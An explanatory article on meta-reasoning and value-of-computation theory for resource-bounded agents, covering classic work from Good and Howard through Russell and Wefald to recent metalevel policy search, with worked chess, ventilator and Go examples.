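# Reasoning about reasoning and computing about computation as requirements for general intelligence

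## The claim and the terms it uses

Meta-reasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, means working out which computations to perform, in what order and for how long. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science study it because neither people nor computers have unlimited time to think. Some make the stronger claim that a highly intelligent agent with limited computing power must reason about its own reasoning, learn how to learn, and form beliefs about what programs will output. In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and a bounded agent is one with limited time, memory or number of operations. Every person is a bounded agent, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out, though philosophers disagree about how far that fact should shape theories of rationality.

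The simplest case is a planning program. *Metareasoning* (Cox and Raja 2008), a short manifesto for the field, describes a planner that always has a current best plan and can keep improving it. (Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm because it can return an answer whenever it is stopped.) At each point, the program has to compare the improvement it expects from more planning with the loss it expects from the delay, and then either keep planning or carry out the plan it has. An essay on the website Edge gives a human example, in which deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

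Two kinds of work are going on in the planner. Building and improving plans is the object level, the reasoning that works directly on the problem. Comparing the benefit of more planning with its cost is the meta level, which monitors or steers the object level. In chess, looking ahead through possible moves belongs to the object level, and choosing when to stop looking ahead belongs to the meta level. Cox and Raja draw the whole arrangement as a pair of loops:

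```
           action selection                control
 DOING    <----------------   REASONING  <----------   METAREASONING
 (ground                      (object                  (meta
 level)   ---------------->    level)    ---------->    level)
             perception                  monitoring
```

The loop on the left is the ordinary one, in which an agent perceives the world, reasons and acts. The loop on the right has the same structure, but the agent's reasoning takes the place of the world. The planner mostly illustrates control. Cox and Raja illustrate monitoring with Meta-AQUA, a program that reads stories and tries to explain odd events in them. It keeps a trace of its decisions as it reads. When an explanation fails, a learning component uses the trace to work out why the reasoning went wrong, then sets goals for what to learn next. Meta-AQUA never acts in the world, so monitoring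 does not depend on having actions to choose.

Psychologists had drawn a similar line in the study of memory. In Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens's 1990 model, searching your memory for a name is object-level work, while sensing how close you are to recalling it and deciding whether to continue is meta-level work. The meta level contains a model of the object level, but not the reverse. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) translates Nelson and Narens's model into algorithms.

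### Meta-reasoning, meta-learning and meta-computation

Cox and Raja concede in the introduction to their later book, *Metareasoning*, that nobody agrees on a definition of metareasoning and that authors use different words for the same idea. The definitions below are therefore partly a matter of choice.

Meta-reasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform. A student does this in an exam when they notice they have made little progress on a question after ten minutes and move on to the next.

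Meta-learning is learning from many tasks how to learn a new one faster. Someone who has learned four languages usually picks up a fifth more quickly, partly because she knows which patterns to look for and which ways of practising work for her. According to Oh and Gobet, meta-learning makes better use of limited data across tasks, while meta-reasoning makes better use of limited time and effort within a task.

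Meta-computation means treating programs as objects to analyse, predict, transform or search for, instead of only running them. For example, a cook might read two recipes, which are programs of sorts, and see that both make the same sauce but one takes a third of the time. The cook has then learned something about two procedures without carrying out either.

An agent can combine these abilities freely. A chess player who learns over hundreds of games which positions deserve long thought has acquired a meta-reasoning skill through meta-learning, and a program that predicts the result of a search to decide whether to run it is using meta-computation for meta-reasoning. But an agent can also have one of these abilities without the others, so an argument that it needs one is not necessarily an argument that it needs the rest.

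This literature relies mainly on three arguments. Computing power is scarce, so an agent that uses it well will outperform an equally equipped agent that uses it badly. No fixed way of learning suits every task, so an agent that faces many kinds of task has to adapt how it learns. And an agent can learn a great deal by thinking before it acts, as when someone who has just read the rules of chess finds good moves by working through positions in her head.

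### Helpful, efficient, general

Writers draw conclusions of very different strength from these arguments, sometimes within a single paragraph.

The modest conclusion is that the abilities help on some tasks, meaning that an agent with them does better than an otherwise identical agent without them, even after accounting for the extra computation. Cox, Mohammad and colleagues take a similar view when they describe metacognition (the psychologists' broader word for knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) as in some sense an add-on, which improves behaviour indirectly by improving thinking. One fair comparison is enough to support this claim, while refuting it would require showing that the overhead cancels the gains on every task. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that meta-level computations take time and that the meta-level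 problem is often harder than the object-level one. They also grant that crude versions, such as rules that limit lookahead in chess programs, have proved useful. This shows that the abilities help on at least one task, but leaves open how often and how much they help.

The much stronger efficiency claim is that any agent that gets the most, or nearly the most, out of a limited budget must have these abilities. Examples of successful agents that have them can't establish this, because other agents might do as well without them. Supporting the claim would take an argument that every agent without the abilities falls short of the best by some margin. A single agent with no meta level that matches the best on the same budget would refute it. The natural standard is bounded optimality, which means doing as well as any program could on the given hardware in the given environment. *Position: Artificial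 Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence* (2026) makes roughly this claim. It notes that cognitive scientists have long posited metacognition as a key to general intelligence, but it bases its own case on the growing amount of computation that AI systems require.

The generality claim is that any agent able to handle a wide range of tasks must have these abilities, however much computing power it has. A slow, wasteful agent that lacked them but could still do every task would refute this claim but not the efficiency claim. Support for the generality claim would have to come from tasks that no agent without these abilities can do with any amount of computing power.

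Generality and efficiency are easy to conflate because enough inefficiency amounts to a loss of generality, if "general" means general in practice, on hardware that could exist. Russell and Subramanian mention a kind of chess program that can play in principle, since it always finds the correct move eventually, but is useless in a real game because it might need 10<sup>50</sup> times more time than any game allows. *Doing more with less* (Griffiths, Callaway and colleagues, 2019) calls meta-reasoning and meta-learning "crucial to this kind of general intelligence", where "this kind" refers to human minds, which solve many sorts of problem with a fixed amount of computation and limited experience. The claim covers general agents on a tight budget, not every conceivable general agent, and it does not imply that a general agent must be anywhere near the best possible for its budget.

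The claim also depends heavily on the definition of "general intelligence", because some definitions already include the conclusion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, cites an early definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". That definition makes the generality claim nearly true by stipulation, at least for self-monitoring. The same is true of the Levels of AGI framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that framework makes metacognitive capabilities, such as knowing when to ask a human for clarification, a prerequisite for generality, and counts learning new skills among the metacognitive tasks that mark a system as general.

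Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a well-known definition that *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* quotes and criticises. The definition does not mention how an agent works internally, so anyone who adopts it has to argue separately that intelligence requires a meta level. Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, argues that because humans can design learning agents, an artificial general intelligence should be able to as well. This is a reason to expect such a system to be capable of meta-computation as a task, but whether it must use meta-computation in its own everyday thinking is a separate question.

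Burnell and colleagues are more careful than most. They list metacognition among ten faculties and only hypothesise that the ten capture what a highly general and capable system needs. They expect that a system with a significant weakness in one of them will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most humans can perform. They add that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to artificial systems. Tests could show this version of the generality claim to be false.

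### Explicit and implicit meta-reasoning

Suppose a chess program estimates, before each move, how much another second of search is likely to improve its choice, and stops when the improvement isn't worth the time. On its usual hardware, it stops after looking eight moves ahead. Another program is coded to stop at eight moves, so on that hardware the two may play identically. The first program has an explicit meta level, a part that represents the object-level computations and selects among them, while the other only behaves as if it had one. If both are given less time, the first program adjusts its search, but the other runs out of time because it still tries to look eight moves ahead.

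The programmer worked out how long the second program should think. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) similarly observes that traditional machine learning systems have not needed to assess their own capabilities or choose their own learning strategies, because their dataset, learning algorithm and objective are fixed in advance. The "require" in the title applies to agents that are meant to keep improving themselves with minimal supervision. For other agents, the meta-level work may have happened earlier, outside the agent.

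Many designs fall between a separate module and a fixed rule. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent neural network, one whose internal state carries over from each step to the next, that learns to select computations. The selection depends on the situation, but it is encoded in learned weights rather than in a hand-written meta-level component. Under the theory of human skill in *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), people can similarly turn deliberate control of their thinking into an automatic habit through practice. Control can also be distributed. In a hypothesis market, hypotheses or programs bid against one another with limited wealth, and the bidding can ration computation without an overseer.

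Several internal mechanisms can often explain the same behaviour, so researchers compare models of it. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) recorded how people's planning changed with experience, fitted competing models to the data, and tested, among other things, whether people have a separate mechanism for deciding when to stop planning. Even less is settled about language models, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds it unclear whether they can exhibit or mimic metacognitive behaviour, in what settings and to what extent.

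Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) offer a useful minimum standard in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*. Monitoring counts as metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control. A confidence score that a program prints beside its answer does not qualify if nothing in the system uses it. They focus on function and set aside conscious awareness.

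The efficiency and generality claims therefore have a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a successful bounded agent must behave as if something were rationing its computation sensibly. This is nearly trivial, since an agent that routinely thought for far too long or far too briefly would not succeed. On the strong reading, which is the one in dispute, the agent must contain a part, or at least a process, that represents its own computations and chooses among them. Russell and Subramanian instead judge an agent first by what it does, leaving open "whether it thinks at all".

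### Terms from the theory

The formal work relies on a handful of ideas that are simpler than their names.

A Markov decision process is a model of choice over time. It consists of a set of states (such as the positions in a board game), the actions available in each state, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Theorists of meta-reasoning use the same structure to model an agent's reasoning, where the states are what the agent has worked out so far and the actions are further computations, plus the option to stop and act.

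For an agent with unlimited computing power, the best policy is to pick the best action in every state. *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, an online essay, points out that this is no longer true once the policy has to be an algorithm whose use of resources matters. The best policy will then sometimes pick a worse action, because finding the best one would take more resources than the improvement is worth.

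A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to hypotheses before it has any data. A doctor uses one when a patient in Oslo has a fever and the doctor thinks of influenza before malaria. Meta-learning is learning from many tasks which hypotheses to favour on the next. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) explains that this is similar to learning a prior, and that for at least one popular method the correspondence is exact.

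Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a stated better policy. If a gambler wins 70 coins in an evening but would have won 90 by always playing the better of two machines, the gambler's regret is 20. The policy must be stated because the amount of regret depends on it. A bounded agent will have high regret compared with a rival that computes everything instantly, but much lower regret compared with the best program its own hardware could run.

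Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent already knows the result of every computation and every logical consequence of what it believes. Standard probability theory includes this assumption, but real reasoners do not meet it. Most people who can multiply, for example, do not know offhand that 8,633 is 89 times 97, even though working it out takes only multiplication. A logically omniscient agent would gain nothing from running a computation, because it would already have the answer. It would therefore have no use for meta-reasoning and no reason to predict what a program will output. Learning how to learn would still be useful, because the agent could still lack data, so the arguments for the three abilities do not all rest on the same limitation.

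### What proofs, programs and measurements can show

A proof can establish that an ability is necessary, but only for the agents and environments covered by its assumptions. A theorem that some agent with a meta level achieves low regret shows only that the design is sufficient. To show that a meta level is necessary, a proof must establish that every agent without one does worse. A proof can also show that an ability is unnecessary by giving an example of an agent that lacks it and does as well as any agent could.

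If a program improves when its builders add a meta level, even after counting the extra computation, that supports the helpfulness claim for that program on those tasks. No number of such programs can show that a meta level is the only way to do as well. A single general system without meta-level ability would refute the generality claim, but it is hard to establish that a system lacks the ability, because it may have emerged in the learned weights.

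Behavioural measurements show what existing people and machines do. They can show that capable agents think longer when it helps, and they can support one model of the mechanism over another, but they cannot rule out designs that nobody has built. A good score may also be misleading. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) warns that systems might solve general tasks through compensatory strategies, without the underlying ability that people use. Burnell and colleagues deliberately test what a system can accomplish and not how it does so, which allows fair comparisons with humans but does not separate the explicit and implicit cases. They also report that existing benchmarks have large gaps in several areas, including metacognition.

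## Theory: what a computation is worth

The argument from scarcity is that an agent with limited time does better if it spends that time on the computations that help most. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue had to evaluate 200 million positions per second, while Kasparov evaluated about three. The paper calls the efficient use of limited computation "the essence of intelligence" and credits the idea to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, computer scientists who did much of the early work on the subject.

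The match is weaker evidence for meta-reasoning than it looks. A player who judges positions more accurately can play as well while examining fewer, even if he is no better at choosing which ones to examine. Kasparov's play shows that a chess player can reach that level with very little explicit search, but not how much of the reduction in search came from choosing what to search.

Schut and Wooldridge (2001) go further in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*. They write that because an agent's computation is limited, the agent must have a mechanism for making the best possible use of it. This claim needs more support, since a designer can sometimes decide in advance how to use the computation, as with the chess program coded to stop at eight moves. Assessing the claim requires a measure of how much a computation is worth, which decision theorists began to develop in the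 1960s.

### From information to computation

In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how to put a value on information. For example, a geological survey is worth something to an oil company only if some possible result would change its decision about where to drill.

According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson extended this idea to computation in 1968, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Good also distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory and ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, while Type II accounts for them. Good's procedure for chess was simple and nearly practical, but Russell and Subramanian judge it far from optimal.

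Unlike a survey, which gives the agent new information from outside, a computation only derives what already follows from the information the agent has, so it would be worth nothing to a logically omniscient agent. The theory therefore treats the result of an unfinished calculation as uncertain and assigns probabilities to the possible results, as the oil company would for the survey.

The value of a computation C is then:

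```
V(C)  =  Σ_r P(r | e) · max_a U(a | e, r)   −   max_a U(a | e)   −   cost(C)
```

- e is what the agent has worked out so far.
- r is a possible result of the computation, and P(r | e) is the probability the agent gives to that result beforehand.
- U(a | e) is how good the agent expects action a to be, given what it has worked out, and U(a | e, r) is how good it will expect a to be if the result is r.
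- max_a picks out the action with the highest expected worth.
- Σ_r adds up over all possible results.
- cost(C) is the price of the time, energy or lost opportunity, in the same units as the actions.

The first term is how well the agent expects to do if it thinks and then acts. The second is how well it expects to do if it acts now.

Suppose a chess player has a safe move, A, worth 5, and a sacrifice, B, worth either 8 or 0 with equal chance. Working out B's value takes time worth 0.5. If she doesn't think first, she plays A and gets 5, because B is worth only 4 on average. If she does, half the time she finds that B is worth 8 and plays it, and half the time she finds that it is worth 0 and plays A, so she gets (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 on average. Thinking therefore gains her 1.5, or 1 after subtracting the value of the time.

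If the sacrifice were worth 4 or 0 instead, the same computation would be worth −0.5, since she would play A whatever the result. A computation can also help by lowering her opinion of the move she currently prefers. Here too, the benefit comes only from results that would change her choice.

### Horvitz and the ventilator

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, put this idea into a medical program and called the quantity the expected value of computation. Their general formula compares the agent's total utility before and after the computation. When benefits and costs are additive, the formula reduces to the gain in "object-level utility" (the worth of the decision itself) minus the increase in "inference-related cost" (resources such as time and memory).

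In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody treats her, she may have a cardiac arrest. If she isn't, a ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. Treatment is the better choice when the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold determined by the values of the four possible outcomes.

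The program calculates this probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. The time needed for an exact calculation can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so Horvitz and colleagues used a method that gradually tightens an upper and a lower bound on the probability. The method splits the problem into simpler ones, 144 in one case, and solves the most informative first. Each took about 12 seconds on a computer of the time, and the gap between the bounds typically halved every 36 seconds.

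Suppose treatment is right whenever the probability exceeds 0.3, and after 72 seconds the program has narrowed the probability to between 0.45 and 0.70. Treatment is right wherever the final answer falls in that range, so more computing would be worthless and would delay the patient's treatment. In their sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that the bounds could cross the threshold well before the calculation finished.

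To apply the formula, the program also needs beliefs about its own future beliefs, such as where its bounds are likely to be after another minute of work. It can estimate this from how quickly the bounds tightened on earlier problems. Horvitz and colleagues also define the expected value of perfect computation, which is what the agent would gain from getting the final answer instantly and without using any resources. For the chess player this is 1.5, the most she could gain from any amount of real thinking. The researchers acknowledge that calculating the value of computation during an emergency can itself take significant time, and suggest doing some of the analysis beforehand.

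### Anytime algorithms

The bounding method is an anytime algorithm, like the planner described earlier. Schut and Wooldridge add two properties to the usual definition: an agent can suspend and resume the algorithm with almost no overhead, and the answers improve predictably with time. One example is a program for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of places. The program starts with any tour and keeps making changes that shorten it.

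An algorithm's performance profile is the expected quality of its answer as a function of running time. In 1989 Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean showed how an agent can use these profiles to divide its thinking time between several upcoming events. Suppose a delivery robot must respond to one event at noon and another at one o'clock. Their procedure works backwards from the last event. It assigns all the time between noon and one to the second event, because preparing for the first is useless once it has happened. It then divides the time before noon into slices and gives each slice to the event whose response would improve more.

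Boddy and Dean proved that this schedule is optimal, provided the agent knows when the events will occur and each task has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra minute brings no more improvement than the one before. Diminishing returns make it safe to judge the next slice of thinking by its immediate benefit. Boddy and Dean also extended the procedure to events with uncertain timing.

### Russell and Wefald: choosing one step at a time

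Boddy and Dean's agent allocates stretches of time to whole algorithms. Russell and Wefald instead divided thinking into small steps and treated each step as an action, to be compared with every other step and with acting immediately. They set out the general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). At any moment, their agent has a default action, which is the one it would take if it stopped thinking now. The net value of a computation is the utility of carrying it out minus the utility of taking the default action at once. The ideal procedure has two steps:

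1. Keep performing the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive value.
2. Take the action that is now the default.

Schut and Wooldridge explain that separating this value into a benefit and a time cost requires the time cost to depend only on how long the computation lasts and to be the same whichever action the agent takes. These conditions are often reasonable in a game with a clock. They fail for the ventilator, where delay makes treatment less useful to a patient in respiratory failure but does no harm to one who never needed it.

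A computation is fairly easy to value when it leads directly to an action, but much harder when it only informs further computation, because its value then depends on everything the agent might go on to compute. Russell and Wefald therefore made two simplifications. Their "meta-greedy" agent considers only single steps, not sequences of them, and under the "single-step assumption" it values each step as though the agent had to act immediately afterwards.

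Russell and Wefald tested the idea on the board game Othello. The standard method, alpha–beta search, looks ahead to a fixed depth and skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) reports that their program soundly beat an alpha–beta program while examining significantly fewer positions, although both scored positions the same way.

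Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) describes a refined version. The original program examined all of the opponent's replies to a move at once, while the refined one examines them one at a time and estimates what examining the rest might show. If each unexamined reply has a probability Q of refuting the move, and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of n replies refutes it is 1 − (1 − Q)<sup>n</sup>. With Q at 10 per cent, four unexamined replies leave a 34 per cent chance of a refutation. If two of them prove harmless, the chance falls to 19 per cent, and the program may do better to examine a different move.

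Russell set the program's cost of time so that it would play at least as well as alpha–beta. In 16 games against an alpha–beta search of depth two, each program won eight, but Russell's examined 9,280 positions while alpha–beta examined 44,866. In eight games against a search of depth six, Russell's program won six and examined 76,371 positions, about one-sixtieth as many as its opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games is a small sample. Russell also concedes that the exact formula is hard to evaluate during a game, so the saving in time must have been smaller than the saving in positions.

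*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's 1991 book, gives two reasons not to compute: the loss from the time spent would exceed the gain, or the result couldn't make a difference. The single-step assumption can lead an agent to misjudge whether a result could make a difference.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

Suppose A is still worth 5, but B is now the sum of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. Revealing a part reduces the payoff by 0.1. B is worth 3 on average, so A is the default choice.

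If the player reveals one part and finds a 3, B is worth 4.5 on average, which is still less than 5. If she finds a 0, B is worth 1.5. She would choose A in both cases, so the first computation appears to have no benefit and a net value of −0.1. An agent that looks only one step ahead stops here and takes A.

But one time in four both parts are worth 3, which makes B worth 6. The best plan is to reveal one part, then reveal the other only if the first is 3. This improves the result by 1 a quarter of the time, which raises the average by 0.25. The player always does the first computation and does the second half the time, which subtracts 0.15 on average and leaves a net gain of 0.10. Revealing both parts regardless would subtract 0.2 and leave a net gain of only 0.05.

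The example violates the condition of diminishing returns because the first step is worth nothing by itself and the second can be worth a lot. Real problems often have this structure. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One reassuring simulation may not justify staying, but two or more might. Russell and Wefald themselves called their assumption "untenable in general".

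### Thinking as a Markov decision process

To find plans like this one, an agent has to treat thinking as a sequence of choices. Hay and colleagues model it as a Markov decision process:

- A state, or belief state, records the results of the computations so far. The actions are the remaining computations, plus the option to stop, which leads to an end state.
- A computation moves the agent to a new belief state. The probability of each new state is the probability of the corresponding result, given the results so far.
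- Each computation brings a reward of −c, where c is its cost. Stopping brings the expected worth of the best object-level action in the current belief state.

The agent can find the best policy for the two-part problem by working backwards from the states in which it has revealed both parts. The values below leave out costs it has already incurred.

| Revealed so far | Value of stopping | Value of revealing another part | Best choice |
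|---|---:|---:|---|
| Both parts, both worth 3 | 6 | – | Stop and take B |
| Both parts, at least one worth 0 | 5 | – | Stop and take A |
| One part, worth 3 | 5 | 5.40 | Reveal the other |
| One part, worth 0 | 5 | 4.90 | Stop and take A |
| Nothing | 5 | 5.10 | Reveal a part |

The 5.40 is the average of 6 and 5, minus 0.1. The 5.10 in the last row is the average of 5.40 and 5, minus 0.1. That is 0.10 more than the value of stopping, a gain the single-step agent misses.

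Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the two-part problem, perfect information is worth 0.25, so the limit is an average of 2.5 computations, and the best policy uses 1.5.

This limit applies only to the average. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent can simulate the second with little computation. The evidence depends only on the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures. Whenever the two are equal, the agent is in the same position as at the start, except for the computation it has already used, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again. The agent will eventually stop with probability one, but the number of simulations it might run has no upper bound. Even an agent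 that thinks optimally will therefore sometimes use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth.

They also proved that the myopic policy, which looks only one step ahead, computes only when the optimal policy would too. A myopic agent may therefore stop too early, but it never computes for too long. If the myopic policy would stop now and in every belief state the agent could reach from here, stopping now is optimal. The two-part problem does not meet this condition because the myopic policy would continue after finding a 3.

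For some problems, these results give a firm limit on the number of simulations. Suppose the agent is choosing between an action with a known success rate λ and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best policy then runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where c is the utility deducted for each one. If λ is 0.5 and c is 0.01, the limit is 22.

The value of a computation also depends on what other options are available. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Under certain conditions, the gambler can score each machine using only that machine's own record and always play the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues showed that this method doesn't work for choosing computations. Suppose one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and another either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances. If these are the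 only options, checking the first brings an average benefit of 0.25, while checking the second brings none, because even its lower value beats the first option's average of 0. If a third option worth exactly 1 is added, checking the first still brings 0.25, but checking the second now brings 0.375. The third option therefore changes which computation is best, even though the two uncertain options stay the same.

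### Better approximations, and a test in Go

Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise between the myopic policy and the best one. Their "blinkered" policy considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same object-level action. It would solve the two-part problem because both computations concern B. The policy requires each computation to be informative about only one action, which lets the agent work out the plan for each action separately. In simulated choices between 25 actions, the blinkered policy did significantly better than every other policy they tried, while the myopic policy soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

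Hay and colleagues then turned to Go. At the time, leading programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and picks the move that does best. To decide which moves to simulate, these programs commonly used a rule called UCT, adapted from a method for bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines. Hay and colleagues argue that this method is a poor fit because a gambler loses money on a bad machine, whereas simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. UCT is therefore too reluctant to examine moves that currently look weak. Bandit methods also provide no rule for when to stop, because they assume an endless series of trials.

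Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose which of its immediate moves to simulate by estimating the value of information. Deeper in the tree, it still used UCT. When no simulation seemed worth the computing time, the program moved and saved its unused simulations for later turns. On a small 9-by-9 board, with 10,000 simulations per turn, the modified program won 64 per cent of its games against the UCT version. They ran 1,000 games for each setting, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

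The benefit was largest for intermediate numbers of simulations. With too few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, saved simulations helped little in later turns. The result supports the helpfulness claim, but Hay and colleagues chose the penalty for each simulation by experiment, and part of the improvement came from saving simulations for later turns. The UCT version also saved simulations, but to a different extent because it kept its own stopping rule. Both programs lacked the features of Pachi's strongest engine.

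### Learning what to compute

Finding the exact best policy is practical only for small problems, so Callaway and colleagues had a program learn an approximate policy from practice. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, starts from the observation that the benefit of thinking usually lies between the benefit of a single computation followed by immediate action and the benefit of perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate.

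The method estimates the value of each computation as a weighted mixture:

```
V ≈ w1 · (benefit of one step)
  + w2 · (benefit of knowing everything)
  + w3 · (benefit of knowing everything relevant to this computation)
  − w4 · (cost of one computation)
```

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because one computation may lead to others that will also use the agent's resources. The program tests different weights on practice problems, using a statistical search technique called Bayesian optimization to find ones that work well.

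The two-part problem shows why the mixture helps. With w2 set to 1, w4 to 1.5 and the other weights to 0, the estimate starts at 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, so the agent computes. If the agent finds a 0, B can no longer become the better choice, so the estimate is −0.15 and the agent stops. If it finds a 3, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, so it continues. These weights reproduce the best plan exactly, without the agent searching the whole tree of possibilities.

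Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of artificial problem. In the first, an agent decided how much noisy evidence to gather before making a yes-or-no prediction. The learned policy scored at most 5.19 per cent below the best possible policy and, on average, 20.3 per cent above the single-step policy. The benefit of one step was enough to predict the true value of computation when the penalty for each computation was high, but the benefit of perfect information mattered more when the penalty was low, presumably because an agent that can take many steps gains more from considering them together.

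The second kind of problem was choosing among two to five options, and the third was planning a route through a branching tree of rewards. The scores below are average rewards minus the penalty for computation, and the planning scores are per step of the route.

| Policy | Choosing between options | Planning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best possible | 0.6596 | Too slow to compute for larger trees |
| Blinkered | 0.6559 | 0.368 |
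| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.6535 | 0.392 |
| Single-step | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Always think as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

For the smaller planning trees, where Callaway and colleagues could calculate the optimal policy, the learned policy achieved 98.4 per cent of the optimal score. The last row shows that, in the planning problems, an agent that always thought as much as possible did worse than one that chose a route at random, which would earn an average reward of zero.

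None of these scores includes the time the agent spends deciding what to compute. Callaway and colleagues included it in a simulated tornado emergency, where a manager had 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty was 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hit hard. The manager could run detailed weather simulations, each taking between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy took one to three milliseconds to choose which simulation to run next, and it led to better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly across the cities, however long each simulation took.

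The helpfulness claim needs fair comparisons like this one, but the conditions were favourable. The simulations took vastly longer than the meta-reasoning, and the competing policy was simple. Callaway and colleagues also left out training time, reasoning that an agent could reuse the learned weights many times. They also acknowledge that calculating the benefit of perfect information exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities, and that the method assumes the agent has an exact model of how its own computations work.

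### Unknown environments

In many models of planning, the agent knows the rules of its environment, including the probability of each outcome, and lacks only the time to work out what follows from them. Most real agents also have to learn the rules as they go. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) extends the framework to such agents.

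In the model, a state has three parts: the state of the environment, the agent's beliefs about how the environment works, and its "planning-belief", which records how much of the tree of possible futures it has considered. A physical action changes the environment and gives the agent information about it. A computation changes only the planning-belief, by adding another branch to the tree. When the agent acts, it must take the action that looks best given the branches considered so far. It keeps its partial plans from one round to the next, so thinking and acting alternate throughout the task.

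Godara and Alemán apply the model to bandit problems in which each machine pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The agent starts by assuming that it will always play the machine that currently looks best and never learn anything more. Computation lets it see when trying another machine would lead to higher rewards later.

They prove two theorems for this case. First, an agent following the best policy never thinks before an action unless the thinking will change that action. It can leave any other thinking until the next round, when it will know more and may not need it. Second, considering more branches can raise a machine's apparent value but never lower it. So once a machine looks at least as good as the others could look after unlimited thinking, the agent should stop thinking and play it.

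The first theorem is compatible with the chess player's problem, where thinking was worthwhile even though half the time she still played A. She couldn't predict what she would find, whereas in Godara and Alemán's model, adding a given branch always has the same effect on the agent's estimates. The best policy therefore already takes into account whether a line of thought will change the action. They note the odd consequence that, with two machines, deciding to think at all implies that the answer will be the other machine. Their rules prevent the agent from using this shortcut, and they add that skipping the computation could hurt it later, because it would start the next round with a poorer plan.

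Their simulations covered short tasks with two machines. As the penalty for computation increased, the agents earned less reward, thought less often, and did their thinking earlier in the task. They thought most in environments with rare rewards when the penalty was low, and in environments with plentiful rewards when it was high.

These results come from approximate solutions, because the number of possible planning-beliefs grows exponentially with the length of the task. Godara and Alemán limited how far ahead the agent could plan, and found that loosening the limits, as far as their computers allowed, did not change the solution. They also used the exact solution of the underlying bandit problem to rule out useless computations. A bounded agent wouldn't have that solution, so the model describes how such an agent would ideally ration its thinking but doesn't give it a practical way to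 do so.

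## Theory: whether the best bounded agent needs a meta level

An agent that estimates the value of a computation before running it spends time on the estimate. It could first ask whether the estimate is worth making, but answering that would take time too, and so would deciding whether to answer. Anyone who claims that a good bounded agent must reason about its own reasoning has to explain where this regress stops and why it couldn't stop earlier, at an agent with no meta level.

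### Where the regress stops

Russell and Subramanian read Good's Type II rationality as requiring that no other combination of deliberation and action would have left the agent better off. This standard accounts for the resources used in deliberation, but not for those needed to find the best combination. In chess with a time limit for each move, the ideal agent would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move any search could have found within the limit. Working out which positions those are might take far longer than the game. Russell and Subramanian conclude that this problem has no solution as long as theorists consider one decision at a time. They propose optimising the agent's whole program instead, since the same program has to handle every decision the agent will face.

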